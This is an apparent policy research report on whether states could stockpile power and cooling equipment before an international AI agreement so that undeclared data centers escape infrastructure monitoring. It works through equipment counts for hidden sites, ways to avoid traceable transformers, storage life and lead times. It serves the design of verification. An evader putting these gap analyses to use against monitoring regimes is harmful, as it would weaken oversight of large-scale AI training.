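# Stockpiling transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment before an AI agreement takes effect

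## Why equipment bought before an AI agreement could escape monitoring

Governments worried about the most powerful AI systems may one day agree to limit how companies and states develop them. Each party would want to verify that the others were complying. Much of this verification would focus on data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train AI models. A large data center draws as much electricity as a town and cannot run without heavy electrical and cooling equipment. A verifier could therefore track the production, sale and delivery of that equipment and ask where each big order ended up. This infrastructure monitoring would aim to find undeclared data centers, which are sites large enough to fall under the agreement but not reported by their owner or host state.

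Monitoring sales after an agreement takes effect would miss equipment a state had already stockpiled. With enough transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment in storage, the state could fit out an undeclared data center without placing any orders that a verifier might notice.

### From the grid to the chip, and out again as heat

Long-distance power lines run at high voltage, often a hundred thousand volts or more, because delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current and so wastes less energy. An AI chip runs at around one volt. Most of the electrical equipment in a data center is there to bring the voltage down to that level and to keep a fault in one place from shutting down everything else.

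The largest single item is usually the power transformer, which sits in a substation at or near the site. It lowers the transmission voltage to a medium voltage, commonly between 10,000 and 35,000 volts, and cables then distribute the power around the site. Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). This rating is slightly higher than the megawatts of real power delivered, because part of the current in an alternating-current system does no useful work. A 100 MVA transformer might supply about 95 MW.

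Switchgear comes next and appears again at every later stage. It consists of the breakers, switches and protective devices that route power and isolate faults. If a cable fails, a breaker upstream has to open within a fraction of a second, or the fault will damage the equipment feeding the cable. Nobody can safely energize a large site without switchgear, so it matters as much to the schedule as the transformers do, although it gets less attention.

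Medium-voltage cables end at the unit transformers, which are rated at a few MVA each and often sit on concrete pads beside the building. Each one feeds a block of the data center at the 400 to 480 volts that building equipment uses. A big site may have only a handful of power transformers but dozens of unit transformers.

The backup system sits between the unit transformer and the computers. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply carry the load for the first seconds or minutes of an outage, and diesel generators take over if the outage lasts. A bank's data center cannot stop, but a training run can restart from its last saved state. An operator who trains models can therefore manage with less backup, and a verifier should not expect every AI site to have bought generators in proportion to its size. Some sites also have their own power plant. If that plant feeds the transmission grid,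 it needs a generator step-up transformer, which raises the plant's output to transmission voltage.

The last power conversions, from alternating to direct current and down to the chip's voltage, happen in power supplies that come with the computers. Infrastructure monitoring covers everything upstream of those power supplies.

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat from the chip to a heat exchanger, which passes it to a loop of water running through the building. A chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, cools that water and moves the heat into a second loop. A cooling tower then removes the heat by evaporating water, or a dry cooler removes it by blowing outside air over coils. In cold weather, or with computers that tolerate warm water, operators can bypass the chiller, and some sites own few chillers or none, so a verifier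 has no fixed number of chillers per megawatt to look for.

Cooling and conversion losses add to the electrical load. Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total power divided by the power its computers use. At a PUE of 1.3, a site with 100 MW of computers draws 130 MW, and its transformers and switchgear have to carry all of it.

Almost none of this equipment is specific to AI. Hospitals, steelworks, office towers and ordinary cloud-computing sites buy the same transformers and chillers from the same manufacturers. Owning them doesn't prove that a state intends to use them for AI, which will matter when the state is asked what equipment it already has.

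### What an agreement might limit

Proposals differ on what an AI agreement would require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers two kinds of violation. The first is an unauthorized training run, such as one that goes ahead without a license or exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The paper puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The second is an unauthorized data center, which breaks a limit on computing capacity or on the speed of its internal network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test frontier models for the help they could give someone building weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before wide deployment.

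Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier's job is much the same whichever rule the parties choose. The verifier must check that declared uses of large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months, comply with the rule, and that no undeclared uses exist. Ruling out undeclared uses means accounting for all the work done in known data centers and making sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

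Undeclared data centers are listed separately because inspectors could account for every hour of every chip at every declared site and still miss a prohibited training run in a building they didn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its whole classification of verification measures on the requirement that the agreement's controls cover any capacity big enough to break it.

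### Who has proposed watching the suppliers

Infrastructure monitoring has supporters, though none of them relies on it heavily. Baker and colleagues list "information from data center suppliers" as one of 15 supplementary mechanisms. Suppliers' public statements and private disclosures could help reveal hidden sites, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. In their scheme, a supplementary mechanism is one that cannot achieve any of the verifier's goals by itself, or that a determined violator could clearly get around even if the verifier ran it well. They include such mechanisms because getting around one can expose the violator to another. For example, a state that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build such things, and an employee there might talk.

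That defense only partly applies to transformers. Ordering equipment through an unusual channel after the agreement takes effect creates new witnesses, but people who handled a routine delivery years earlier saw nothing unusual to report.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could search customs records for unexplained movements of critical hardware, equipment or raw materials, such as a surge of imports into a region well beyond what its declared facilities require. They cite Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks on arms exports before the license, before shipment and after delivery, as a working precedent. They also suggest using financial intelligence, with banks flagging large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware. Their main example of a suspicious import is the advanced AI chip, so applying either method to switchgear extends their idea. They note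 that shell companies can disguise payments and that customs analysis misses older chips and chips a country makes at home. Both gaps in customs analysis are at least as serious for power equipment, because a state that manufactures its own transformers leaves no import record, and a stockpile consists of older equipment bought before the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in eight published proposals, including those by Baker and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues. For new hardware, the categories include chip production tracking, inspections of chip factories, a registry of chip locations and financial intelligence. For hidden sites, they include satellite surveillance, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblower protections and human intelligence. No category covers purchases of power or cooling equipment, partly because the taxonomy merges variants of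 the same approach and gives Baker and colleagues' supplier information no row of its own. Elsewhere, Koopmanschap and Barten mention sales records as one source that can help locate a facility. But a government that used their tables as a checklist would find no measures for tracking transformers, despite the detailed coverage of chips.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this equipment unmonitored. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verifiers should concentrate on chips and treat the search for data centers as the less reliable method. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs only about 6 MW, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many such sites. The paper also uses a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center power served work other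 than AI, so monitoring power equipment would mostly turn up irrelevant buildings. These objections are strongest for small sites and weaker for a single 100 MW site, which needs substation equipment that few private customers buy. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would probably benefit from monitoring data-center construction as well as chips. If infrastructure monitoring is a backup to chip monitoring, a stockpile does harm when chip monitoring has already failed and some chips have gone missing.

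### Watching sales and counting stock

The equipment a country holds at any later date equals what it held at the start, plus what it has made and imported since, minus what it has exported and scrapped. Infrastructure monitoring measures only the changes. Unless the verifier gets the starting figure from another source, it is implicitly treating that figure as zero.

Suppose that in the first year of an agreement, a country's suppliers deliver 1,000 MVA of power transformers, with matching unit transformers and switchgear, and inspectors later find all of it at sites they know about. The delivery records would match the inspections. They would still match if the country also had 150 MVA of the same equipment in storage when the agreement took effect, which is enough for about 110 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.3. Even perfect monitoring of sales under the agreement would miss this equipment,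 because it was bought before the agreement took effect.

Koopmanschap and Barten separate tracking new chips from locating existing ones, and expect most existing capacity to enter the system through declarations when a state joins. They argue that if the tracking works, the search for hidden capacity is needed only at that point, because no more chips can escape monitoring later. Scher and Thiergart's approach similarly locates chips at some initial point, through self-reporting and inspection or at the factory, and then keeps them under watch. Both schemes depend on an initial count. For power and cooling equipment, the equivalent would be a baseline declaration, a party's first report of what it already holds.

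A fixed stock of power equipment also becomes more useful as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart quote an estimate that computing performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. If that pace held for five years, the same transformer would then support about ten times as much computation. Anyone setting a threshold for how much stored equipment matters would have to allow for this.

Equipment ordered before an agreement takes effect but delivered afterward poses a further difficulty. Large electrical equipment arrives many months or years after it is ordered, so on any given day there is a queue of machines that customers have partly paid for and manufacturers have not yet shipped. The agreement has to specify whether suppliers must report orders or deliveries, because a rule covering only new orders would miss this queue, while a rule covering deliveries would miss only the equipment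 that arrived before the agreement took effect.

### The time between first talks and binding rules

Governments sign a treaty to record that they accept its text, but its obligations usually bind them only when it enters into force, after a required number of states have ratified it. In many countries, ratification requires a vote in the legislature, and the process can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994. States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Both treaties were negotiated for years before they were signed, so a buyer who followed the news had notice well before the text was final.

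International law only loosely restrains what states do before a treaty takes effect. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. But buying transformers is ordinary commerce, and a state accused of bad faith could say it needed them for factories, housing or an aging grid. The convention also provides that a treaty does not bind a party in relation to acts that took place before entry into force, unless the parties intended otherwise, so purchases made during negotiation are outside the rules by default. Negotiators can cover those purchases by writing a look-back date into the text, a date before entry into force from which parties must report holdings or transactions.

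Verifiers can also make some use of the time before an agreement takes effect. Scher and Thiergart urge governments to start tracking existing AI chips before any agreement requires it. Governments could do the same with large transformers, whose manufacturers keep order books and delivery records.

As of late November 2026, no binding agreement limits large-scale AI training. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November their leaders reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety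 talks*, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, buyers have years to accumulate equipment, most of them without a treaty in mind, and all of it would count as existing stock when an agreement took effect.

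## How much equipment a hidden data center needs, and how long it keeps

Stockpiling for years helps only if the equipment adds up to a useful data center and still works when its owner wants it. A good test case is a site with 100,000 H100s, which Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimated could do about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of useful training in 100 days. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four cap a single training run, at levels from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The site would pass the lowest cap in about four hours and the highest in under six months.

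By 2026 standards it is not a giant. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in that research group's directory of data centers, the estimate for Google's Nebraska site is already 199,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the computing power of one H100.)

### From 100,000 chips to a list of equipment

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. The figure is based on Nvidia's DGX H100 server, which holds eight of the chips and has a power capacity of 10.2 kW, according to Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023). That is 1.275 kW per chip, including its share of the server's other processors, memory and fans.

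At a PUE of 1.2, the whole site draws 156 MW. With a typical power factor (the ratio of real to apparent power) of 0.95, it needs 164 MVA of transformers.

Engineers prefer not to run a transformer at its limit. A 2.5 MVA unit transformer loaded to 80% carries 2 MVA, so the site needs about 82.

A data center needs far fewer power transformers upstream. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the typical high-voltage unit at 50 to 100 MVA. Its example is a 150 MW campus with two 80 MVA units, or three if the operator wants the campus to keep running when one fails. The test site's load is slightly more than two 80 MVA units can carry, so it needs two of 100 MVA or three of 80 MVA. If one of the three failed, the other two could carry all but 2 or 3% of the load.

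The amount of switchgear depends on the number of transformers. With one low-voltage switchboard for each unit transformer, the site has about 82 switchboards. On the medium-voltage side, if each cable from the substation serves eight unit transformers, or 20 MVA, eleven cables cover the site. A duplicate set, which gives every block two sources, brings the total to 22. Each cable needs a breaker, each power transformer needs a main breaker, and one more breaker ties the two halves of the switchgear together. That comes to about 25 breakers in two line-ups, which are rows of cabinets bolted together around a shared conductor. This is the least certain number in the example because it depends on the cable layout and the voltage. The full load is about 2,900 amperes at 33,000 volts but about 6,900 amperes at 13,800 volts, and a higher current requires more breakers or heavier ones.

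The computers turn nearly all of their 130 MW into heat. Engineers rate chillers in tons of refrigeration, and one ton removes 3.517 kW of heat, so the site needs about 37,000 tons of cooling. That would take 25 chillers of 1,500 tons, a common size for a large central plant, not counting spares. Air-cooled chillers, which release heat directly to the outside air, are smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten put them at a few hundred tons each, and at 400 tons the site would need more than 90.

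### How far the assumptions can move

The 130 MW figure is slightly low because it counts only the servers. Patel and Nishball add roughly 10% for storage, network switches and other equipment, and round the total to about 150 MW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the same 1,275 watts per chip and multiplies by an overhead factor with a median of 1.14, which gives 145 MW for 100,000 chips. The factor's 90% range is 1.00 to 1.35, and the servers-only figure corresponds to a factor of 1.00.

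Computers rarely draw their rated maximum power, though. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put power use in AI training at a little over 80% of rated capacity. An operator willing to cap the chips' power could plan for about 104 MW.

A PUE of 1.2 is realistic at peak load only for a site that can bypass many of its chillers even in hot weather. Published PUEs are averages over time, but transformers have to carry the load on the hottest afternoon. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) reports that Microsoft's figures mostly fall between 1.15 and 1.3. Epoch AI cites a US government-funded survey in which specialized AI facilities averaged 1.14 in 2023, against 1.43 for all data centers. A large water-cooled chiller at full load uses about 0.6 kW of electricity per ton of cooling, so 37,000 tons of cooling takes 22 MW. A PUE of 1.2 allows only 26 MW for everything besides the computers,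 and the remaining 4 MW would not cover the pumps, the cooling-tower fans and the losses in transformers and batteries. One facility in Epoch AI's data has 206 MW of computing equipment and 288 MW of total capacity, a ratio of 1.4.

Epoch AI also uses a rule of thumb for all AI chips, which is to multiply their rated power by 2.5. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need 175 MW, about 12% more than in the worked example.

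The transformer assumptions are better supported. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a Microsoft data hall in which four 3 MVA transformers supply 9.6 MW of computers. Each transformer carries 2.4 MW, or 84% of its rating at a power factor of 0.95, close to the 80% assumed here. They add that operators often plan for a power factor of 0.90 to leave a margin, which would raise the number of transformers in this estimate from 82 to 87.

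The table shows how much the estimate changes when all these choices push it in the same direction. The lean case caps the chips' power and runs every unit transformer at its full rating. The generous case assumes Epoch AI's 145 MW and a PUE of 1.4.

| For 100,000 H100s | Lean | Worked example | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (MW) | 104 | 130 | 145 |
| Whole site (MW) | 125 | 156 | 203 |
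| Apparent power (MVA) | 131 | 164 | 214 |
| Unit transformers of 2.5 MVA | 53 | 82 | 107 |
| Power transformers | two of 80 MVA | two of 100 or three of 80 MVA | three of 80 MVA |
| Cooling (tons) | 30,000 | 37,000 | 41,000 |
| Chillers of 1,500 tons | 20 | 25 | 28 |

A commercial operator would reject the lean design, which has no spare capacity if a transformer fails and little for a heat wave. A state hiding a site has no customers to compensate and could accept both risks, so a verifier should set its thresholds by the lean column. A threshold of 80 unexplained unit transformers for 100,000 H100s could be off by a third.

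These counts exclude backup generators, which a training site can do without. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a standard commercial design in which each unit transformer has its own backup generator, typically of 2 or 3 MW. An owner who stockpiled for that design would also hold about 80 large generators.

### Smaller sites

The same arithmetic scales down in proportion, but the type of equipment changes along the way.

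| H100s | Site load | Unit transformers | Power transformers | Cooling | Useful training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 156 MW | 82 | two or three | 37,000 tons | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 10,000 | 15.6 MW | 9 | one small unit, or none | 3,700 tons | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 1 | none | 370 tons | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

Unit transformers are standard products, whatever the size of the data center. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that designers choose blocks of 2 or 3 MW because many industries use transformers and generators of that size, which makes them cheaper and easier to get. A site with 100,000 H100s is unusual only in how many transformers it needs.

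Manufacturers generally build power transformers to order for a particular transmission line. A site with 10,000 H100s may not need one, because utilities often supply loads of 10 or 15 MW at medium voltage from a substation they already own, if it has enough spare capacity.

Cooling equipment becomes ordinary at a somewhat smaller scale. Koopmanschap and Barten find that large water-cooled plants with cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Vertiv's and Schneider Electric's 1 MW reference designs use air-cooled chillers without towers. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices buy the same chillers. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container and uses air-conditioning units like those on shop roofs.

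The equipment stops being distinctive somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 H100s, or very roughly between 10 MW and 1 MW. Small sites still matter because one with 1,000 H100s could reach the strictest proposed ceiling, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in about 17 days.

An owner could also split a large project among small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centers of 5,000 H100s each, linked over long distances, and suppose that the split raises the cost of the run by 30%, which a state could easily afford. Each site would need four unit transformers at 82% load, so all 20 would need 80, almost exactly as many as a single large site would. The split hardly changes the total demand for unit transformers, switchboards and cooling, but it removes the need for two or three large custom-built power transformers, which are the easiest items on the list for a verifier to trace one by one.

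### Better chips make old transformers more valuable

Scher and Thiergart quote a 1.6-fold annual gain in performance per watt. At that rate, 156 MW of equipment bought for 100,000 H100s will support newer chips equivalent to about 410,000 H100s after three years (1.6<sup>3</sup> is about 4.1).

Most of the evidence points to a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the gain at 1.4-fold a year, based on the best chips of each period, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% in 2026. The chip generations since the H100 suggest slightly less. Epoch AI counts one Nvidia GB200 chip as 2.53 H100s and puts its power draw at 2,090 watts, including its share of servers and networking, against 1,453 for an H100. The GB200 is therefore about 1.76 times as efficient, and it reached customers in volume a little over two years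 after the H100, so the gain was about 1.3-fold a year. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chip implies a similar rate. A Tom's Hardware article on xAI's plans calculated that computing power equal to 50 million H100s would take 35 GW with H100s and about 9.4 GW with Rubin Ultras. That is a 3.7-fold gain over the four or five years between the two chips, or 1.3 to 1.4-fold a year.

OpenAI's disclosures offer a check on how fast computing power per megawatt grows across a whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 powered the equivalent of 103,000 H100s and its 1.9 GW two years later powered 1.7 million, so computing power per megawatt rose about 1.3-fold a year. The check is rough because Epoch AI worked out the computing power from the megawatts and Nvidia's sales mix, and because the fleet still contained old chips.

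Computing power per megawatt can grow faster at individual sites than it does on average. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will go from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment to 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Computing power per megawatt would rise about 2.7-fold in two years, or 1.65-fold a year, as newer chips join or replace several older generations. An owner who stores equipment and later fills the site with the latest chips gets a similar increase. A sensible upper case is therefore 1.6-fold growth a year, and the central case is 1.4-fold.

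| Annual gain in performance per watt | Capacity of the stored equipment after 3 years | After 5 years | Unit transformers needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 220,000 H100-equivalents | 370,000 | 37 |
| 1.4-fold | 270,000 | 540,000 | 30 |
| 1.6-fold | 410,000 | 1,050,000 | 20 |

The last column matters most for writing a rule, because a limit of 80 unit transformers would be out of date within a year.

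This gain depends on getting newer chips. If a state stores transformers and H100s together, it still has 100,000 H100s when it takes them out. If it instead buys only the equipment in 2027, an agreement takes effect in 2030, and chip tracking works from the first day, the best chips it could have hidden would date from 2030. The equipment's gain would then stop after three years, however long it stayed in storage. If some newer chips escape tracking, the gain continues. It also depends on how good the newer chips are. Amazon's Trainium2 became available about two years after the H100 but provides only about 10% more computing power per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's figures. A state that had to rely on its own second-rate chips might see little gain.

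### Liquid cooling and direct current

Stored equipment could also be the wrong kind by the time its owner needs it, because the power and cooling needs of AI hardware have changed quickly since the H100. Four DGX H100 servers in one rack, the cabinet that holds them, draw about 41 kW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that racks of Nvidia's GB200 draw up to 130 kW and need liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. They wrote in 2024 that most data-center designs were not ready for this, and that Meta had demolished a building under construction because its design could not supply enough power per rack.

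Meta's building was obsolete because of how power and cooling reached the racks over the last few meters. The 130 MW in the worked example could feed about 3,200 racks at 41 kW or 1,000 racks at 130 kW, and the load on the unit transformers would be the same. Stored power transformers, medium-voltage switchgear and unit transformers therefore still work with the denser racks. Most low-voltage switchboards do too, because the GB200 racks still take alternating current at about the same voltage.

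Only some of the cooling equipment stockpiled for an older, air-cooled hall would be useful in a liquid-cooled one. Chillers can still cool the building's water loop, but liquid-cooled chips tolerate warmer water, so a stockpile of 25 large chillers may be more than the site needs. The fan units that blow cold air through an older hall would be mostly unnecessary. The stockpiler would also have to buy pipework and coolant distribution units, which are heat exchangers with pumps that pass heat from the liquid in the racks to the building's water loop.

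The owner could also avoid the problem by choosing air-cooled chips. Scher and Thiergart think it plausible that high-performance chips will remain available in air-cooled versions. They may be less efficient or harder to pack together, but an owner with plenty of floor space might accept that.

Moving to 800-volt direct current is a bigger change. Today's racks distribute power at about 50 volts. A rack drawing 1 MW at that voltage would need 20,000 amperes, and the copper to carry it would take up space needed for the computers. At 800 volts the current falls to 1,250 amperes. Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would adopt 800-volt direct current for racks of this class, starting in 2027.

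How much of the stored equipment remains useful depends largely on where power is converted to direct current. In transitional designs, a cabinet next to the racks converts ordinary low-voltage alternating current, so the old unit transformers and switchboards stay in use and only the equipment between the switchboard and the rack becomes redundant. Other designs convert medium-voltage power to 800 volts near the edge of the site, and need no conventional low-voltage switchboards for the computers and sometimes no conventional unit transformers. A stockpiler could avoid the second kind by putting a converter behind each old transformer, with some loss of efficiency. But the converters would be recent products from a small number of suppliers, and the stockpiler would have to buy them late.

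The closer equipment sits to the chip, the more value it therefore loses as technology changes. A stored power transformer has a different weakness, because it works only where the grid voltage matches. A unit built to take 230,000 volts down to 33,000 can't be used on a 138,000-volt line. Technicians can reconnect the windings of some transformers for a second voltage, but a stockpiler without such units has to decide in advance which part of the grid the hidden site will use.

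### What lasts in storage

Heat is what ages a transformer in service. Paper insulates the windings of an oil-filled unit, and it grows brittle over time, faster when hot. IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, gives a formula for this in its guide to loading oil-filled transformers (C57.91). The rate of aging, relative to the rate when the hottest point of the winding is at 110°C, is

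F = exp[15,000/383 − 15,000/(T + 273)]

where T is the temperature of the hottest point in degrees Celsius. At 110°C, F is 1, and the guide's benchmark for insulation life is 180,000 hours, or about 20 years. At 30°C, F is about 0.00003. On that formula, a year in a warehouse ages the paper as much as 17 minutes at 110°C. Engineers use the formula for transformers in operation, and 30°C is well outside the range where it has much practical use, but it leaves little doubt that an idle transformer can outlast an agreement's first decade if it stays dry.

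Stored transformers must be kept dry, because their paper insulation absorbs water from the air, and damp paper insulates badly and ages faster. Manufacturers usually ship large power transformers without their oil, in a tank filled with dry air or nitrogen at slight pressure, which is adequate for a few months. For longer storage, owners usually fill the tank with oil, keep the air above it dry, run the heaters in the control cabinets, check seals and gauges regularly, and test oil samples for moisture. Utilities keep spare units this way for many years. Unit transformers are easier to store, because most oil-filled ones arrive filled and sealed. Dry-type transformers, which use air and resin instead of oil, need a heated building, and technicians may have to dry them out before switching them on.

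Some units will still fail. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that operators with a third power transformer usually run all three at two-thirds load, because defective units tend to fail soon after they first go into service and a transformer left completely unused can deteriorate. Stockpiled transformers could therefore deteriorate in storage, and their owner would learn about defects only when starting up the hidden site, when ordering a replacement could mean a delay of more than a year. A careful stockpiler would probably store at least one extra power transformer.

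Switchgear also keeps well indoors. The main risk is condensation, so manufacturers generally ask customers to store it in a clean, dry, heated space or to power the small heaters inside the cabinets. Most modern medium-voltage breakers interrupt the current in sealed vacuum chambers, which often have a stated shelf life of about 20 years. The grease in the breaker mechanisms hardens sooner, and the electronic relays that detect faults contain capacitors that degrade without power. A technician would need to clean, lubricate and test the equipment before use, and might replace the relays. For a site of this size, with perhaps 100 sets of equipment, that would take a few weeks of skilled work and require no new breakers.

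Chillers are harder to store. They contain motors, bearings, seals, oil and refrigerant under pressure, and a leak in storage lets in air and moisture that corrode the machine from inside. Manufacturers commonly treat anything beyond about six months as long-term storage, which typically requires a protective charge of nitrogen, regular pressure checks, turning the compressor shaft by hand, and a service before the first start. With that care a chiller can last for years, but without it some of the 25 would probably need major repairs. Topping up an old machine could also become expensive, because governments are phasing down many of the older refrigerants under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Cooling towers and dry coolers are simpler and keep better.

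Batteries deteriorate in storage. The lead-acid batteries common in backup systems discharge slowly on the shelf and are permanently damaged if they run flat, so manufacturers usually call for a recharge about every six months at room temperature and more often in a hot building. Even with good care, they often last less than ten years. Lithium-ion batteries lose charge more slowly, but they also need periodic checks and lose capacity while idle. The capacitors in an uninterruptible power supply also deteriorate, and may need a slow, controlled return to full voltage after a year or two without power. Diesel generators last much longer than batteries if the engines are preserved, though untreated fuel can go bad within about a year.

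Any hidden training site of this size needs power transformers, unit transformers and switchgear, which are also the items that last longest in a dry building. The site could do without most of the items that deteriorate fastest, especially batteries. Chillers need steady maintenance, and only some sites can do without them.

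## Whether the equipment could be bought in time

Power transformers and switchgear are among the parts of a hidden data center that keep best in storage, but they are also among the slowest to arrive. A buyer who wants them stockpiled before an agreement takes effect has to order them well ahead. How far ahead depends on the kind of equipment and the buyer's place in the queue, which has grown long since 2021.

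### How long buyers have waited since 2021

Before the pandemic, a buyer could usually get a large power transformer in about a year. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, puts the normal range at 7 to 14 months. Chopra and Boucher, who work at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, report its averages in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Transformer lead times averaged about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, when those for large units ranged from 80 to 210 weeks.

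Other accounts of transformer waiting times start from different baselines. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, describes a Johns Hopkins University study in which the wait rose from around six months in 2022 to more than two years in late 2026. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, from July 2026, gives 24 to 30 months as the wait for large units before the boom. That would mean the average had barely moved, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Some of the remaining disagreement probably arises because "transformer" covers everything from small pole-mounted units to machines weighing hundreds of tons.

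Smaller transformers were also in short supply. Fayyaz reports that lead times for distribution transformers, the class that includes a data center's unit transformers, peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 and then eased. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* gave a lead time of about 75 weeks for pad-mounted units. Pole-top units were already arriving faster, partly because many utilities had stocked up on them.

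The best comparison across types of equipment is the survey in Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), which covers the US market in the second quarter of 2025. The average lead time was 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers (press reports often give 144), 128 for power transformers and 44 for switchgear. The wait for power transformers had fallen by ten weeks in one quarter. Over the same three months, the wait for three-phase pad-mounted transformers, the kind a data center uses as unit transformers, rose from 30 weeks to 46, so a buyer who had planned on 30 weeks would have received them almost four months late.

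The Next Web gave the 128-week average as the current US figure in July 2026, and Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) did the same in August. Both almost certainly used the number from the original survey, so its reappearance is not evidence that the wait stayed the same for a year.

Estimates of delivery times from 2026 differ mostly in whether they describe a typical order or a bad one. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (May 2026) gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Ben Boucher of Wood Mackenzie told Channel Dive the same month that large units could take up to three years. Consultants at PwC, cited by pv magazine, said up to four years. In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported that a company's order could take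 more than three years. The American Public Power Association cites a 2026 Wood Mackenzie report that gives 18 to 36 months for critical data-center components.

For other equipment, the newest figures come from companies that build data centers. The National Law Review reports the lead-time ranges that one US contractor, Terrapin Construction Group, sees in its own 2026 orders, though these are not a national survey. They agree fairly well with McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out*, which puts North American lead times at up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear and 50 for transformers. Linesight's *Supply chain*, a June 2026 review by a construction consultancy, covers cooling equipment and generators.

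| Equipment | US average, second quarter of 2025 | Estimates from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks | Multi-year queues (The Next Web) |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest (Rystad Energy); up to 36 months (Channel Dive) |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | 52 to 80 weeks at medium voltage (National Law Review) |
| Unit transformers | 46 weeks | 40 to 65 weeks (National Law Review) |
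| Chillers and cooling towers | – | 20 to 43 weeks (Linesight) |
| Backup generators | – | Over 100 weeks in the Americas and Europe (Linesight) |
| Gas turbines | – | Several years, and into the 2030s for some models (The Next Web) |

The 80 to 100 MVA power transformers for a 100,000-chip site are far from the largest made. Wood Mackenzie sorts its lead times by type of transformer, not by size, so its 128-week average includes much bigger machines. A reasonable estimate for a new customer ordering this size in North America or Europe is 18 to 30 months, though that is an inference from figures that don't separate out this size.

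Cooling equipment arrives soonest, except for the advanced cooling that dense AI computers need. Linesight's lead times of 20 to 43 weeks apply to conventional machines such as chillers and cooling towers. Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector* reports that 83% of the experts surveyed by the consultancy Turner & Townsend thought suppliers were poorly prepared to deliver advanced cooling. A stockpiler who chose air-cooled chips would avoid that delay.

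Gas turbines have the longest queue. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had a backlog of 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* estimates that the world's turbine makers allocate only about 10 GW a year to the United States. An owner who planned to power a hidden site from a new gas plant would first need turbines, and possibly a generator step-up transformer. Someone starting from nothing in 2026 could get power much sooner from the grid or an existing plant.

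### Why supply has not caught up

US demand for transformers rose for several reasons at once. Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske note in *Mind the gap* that US electricity demand grew 7% between 2019 and 2024 after shrinking slightly over the 2010s. Solar installations multiplied, and every solar farm needs a transformer to connect to the grid. About 40 million distribution transformers, 55% of those in service, were more than 33 years old. Wood Mackenzie estimates that between 2019 and 2025 US demand rose 274% for generator step-up transformers and 116% for power transformers.

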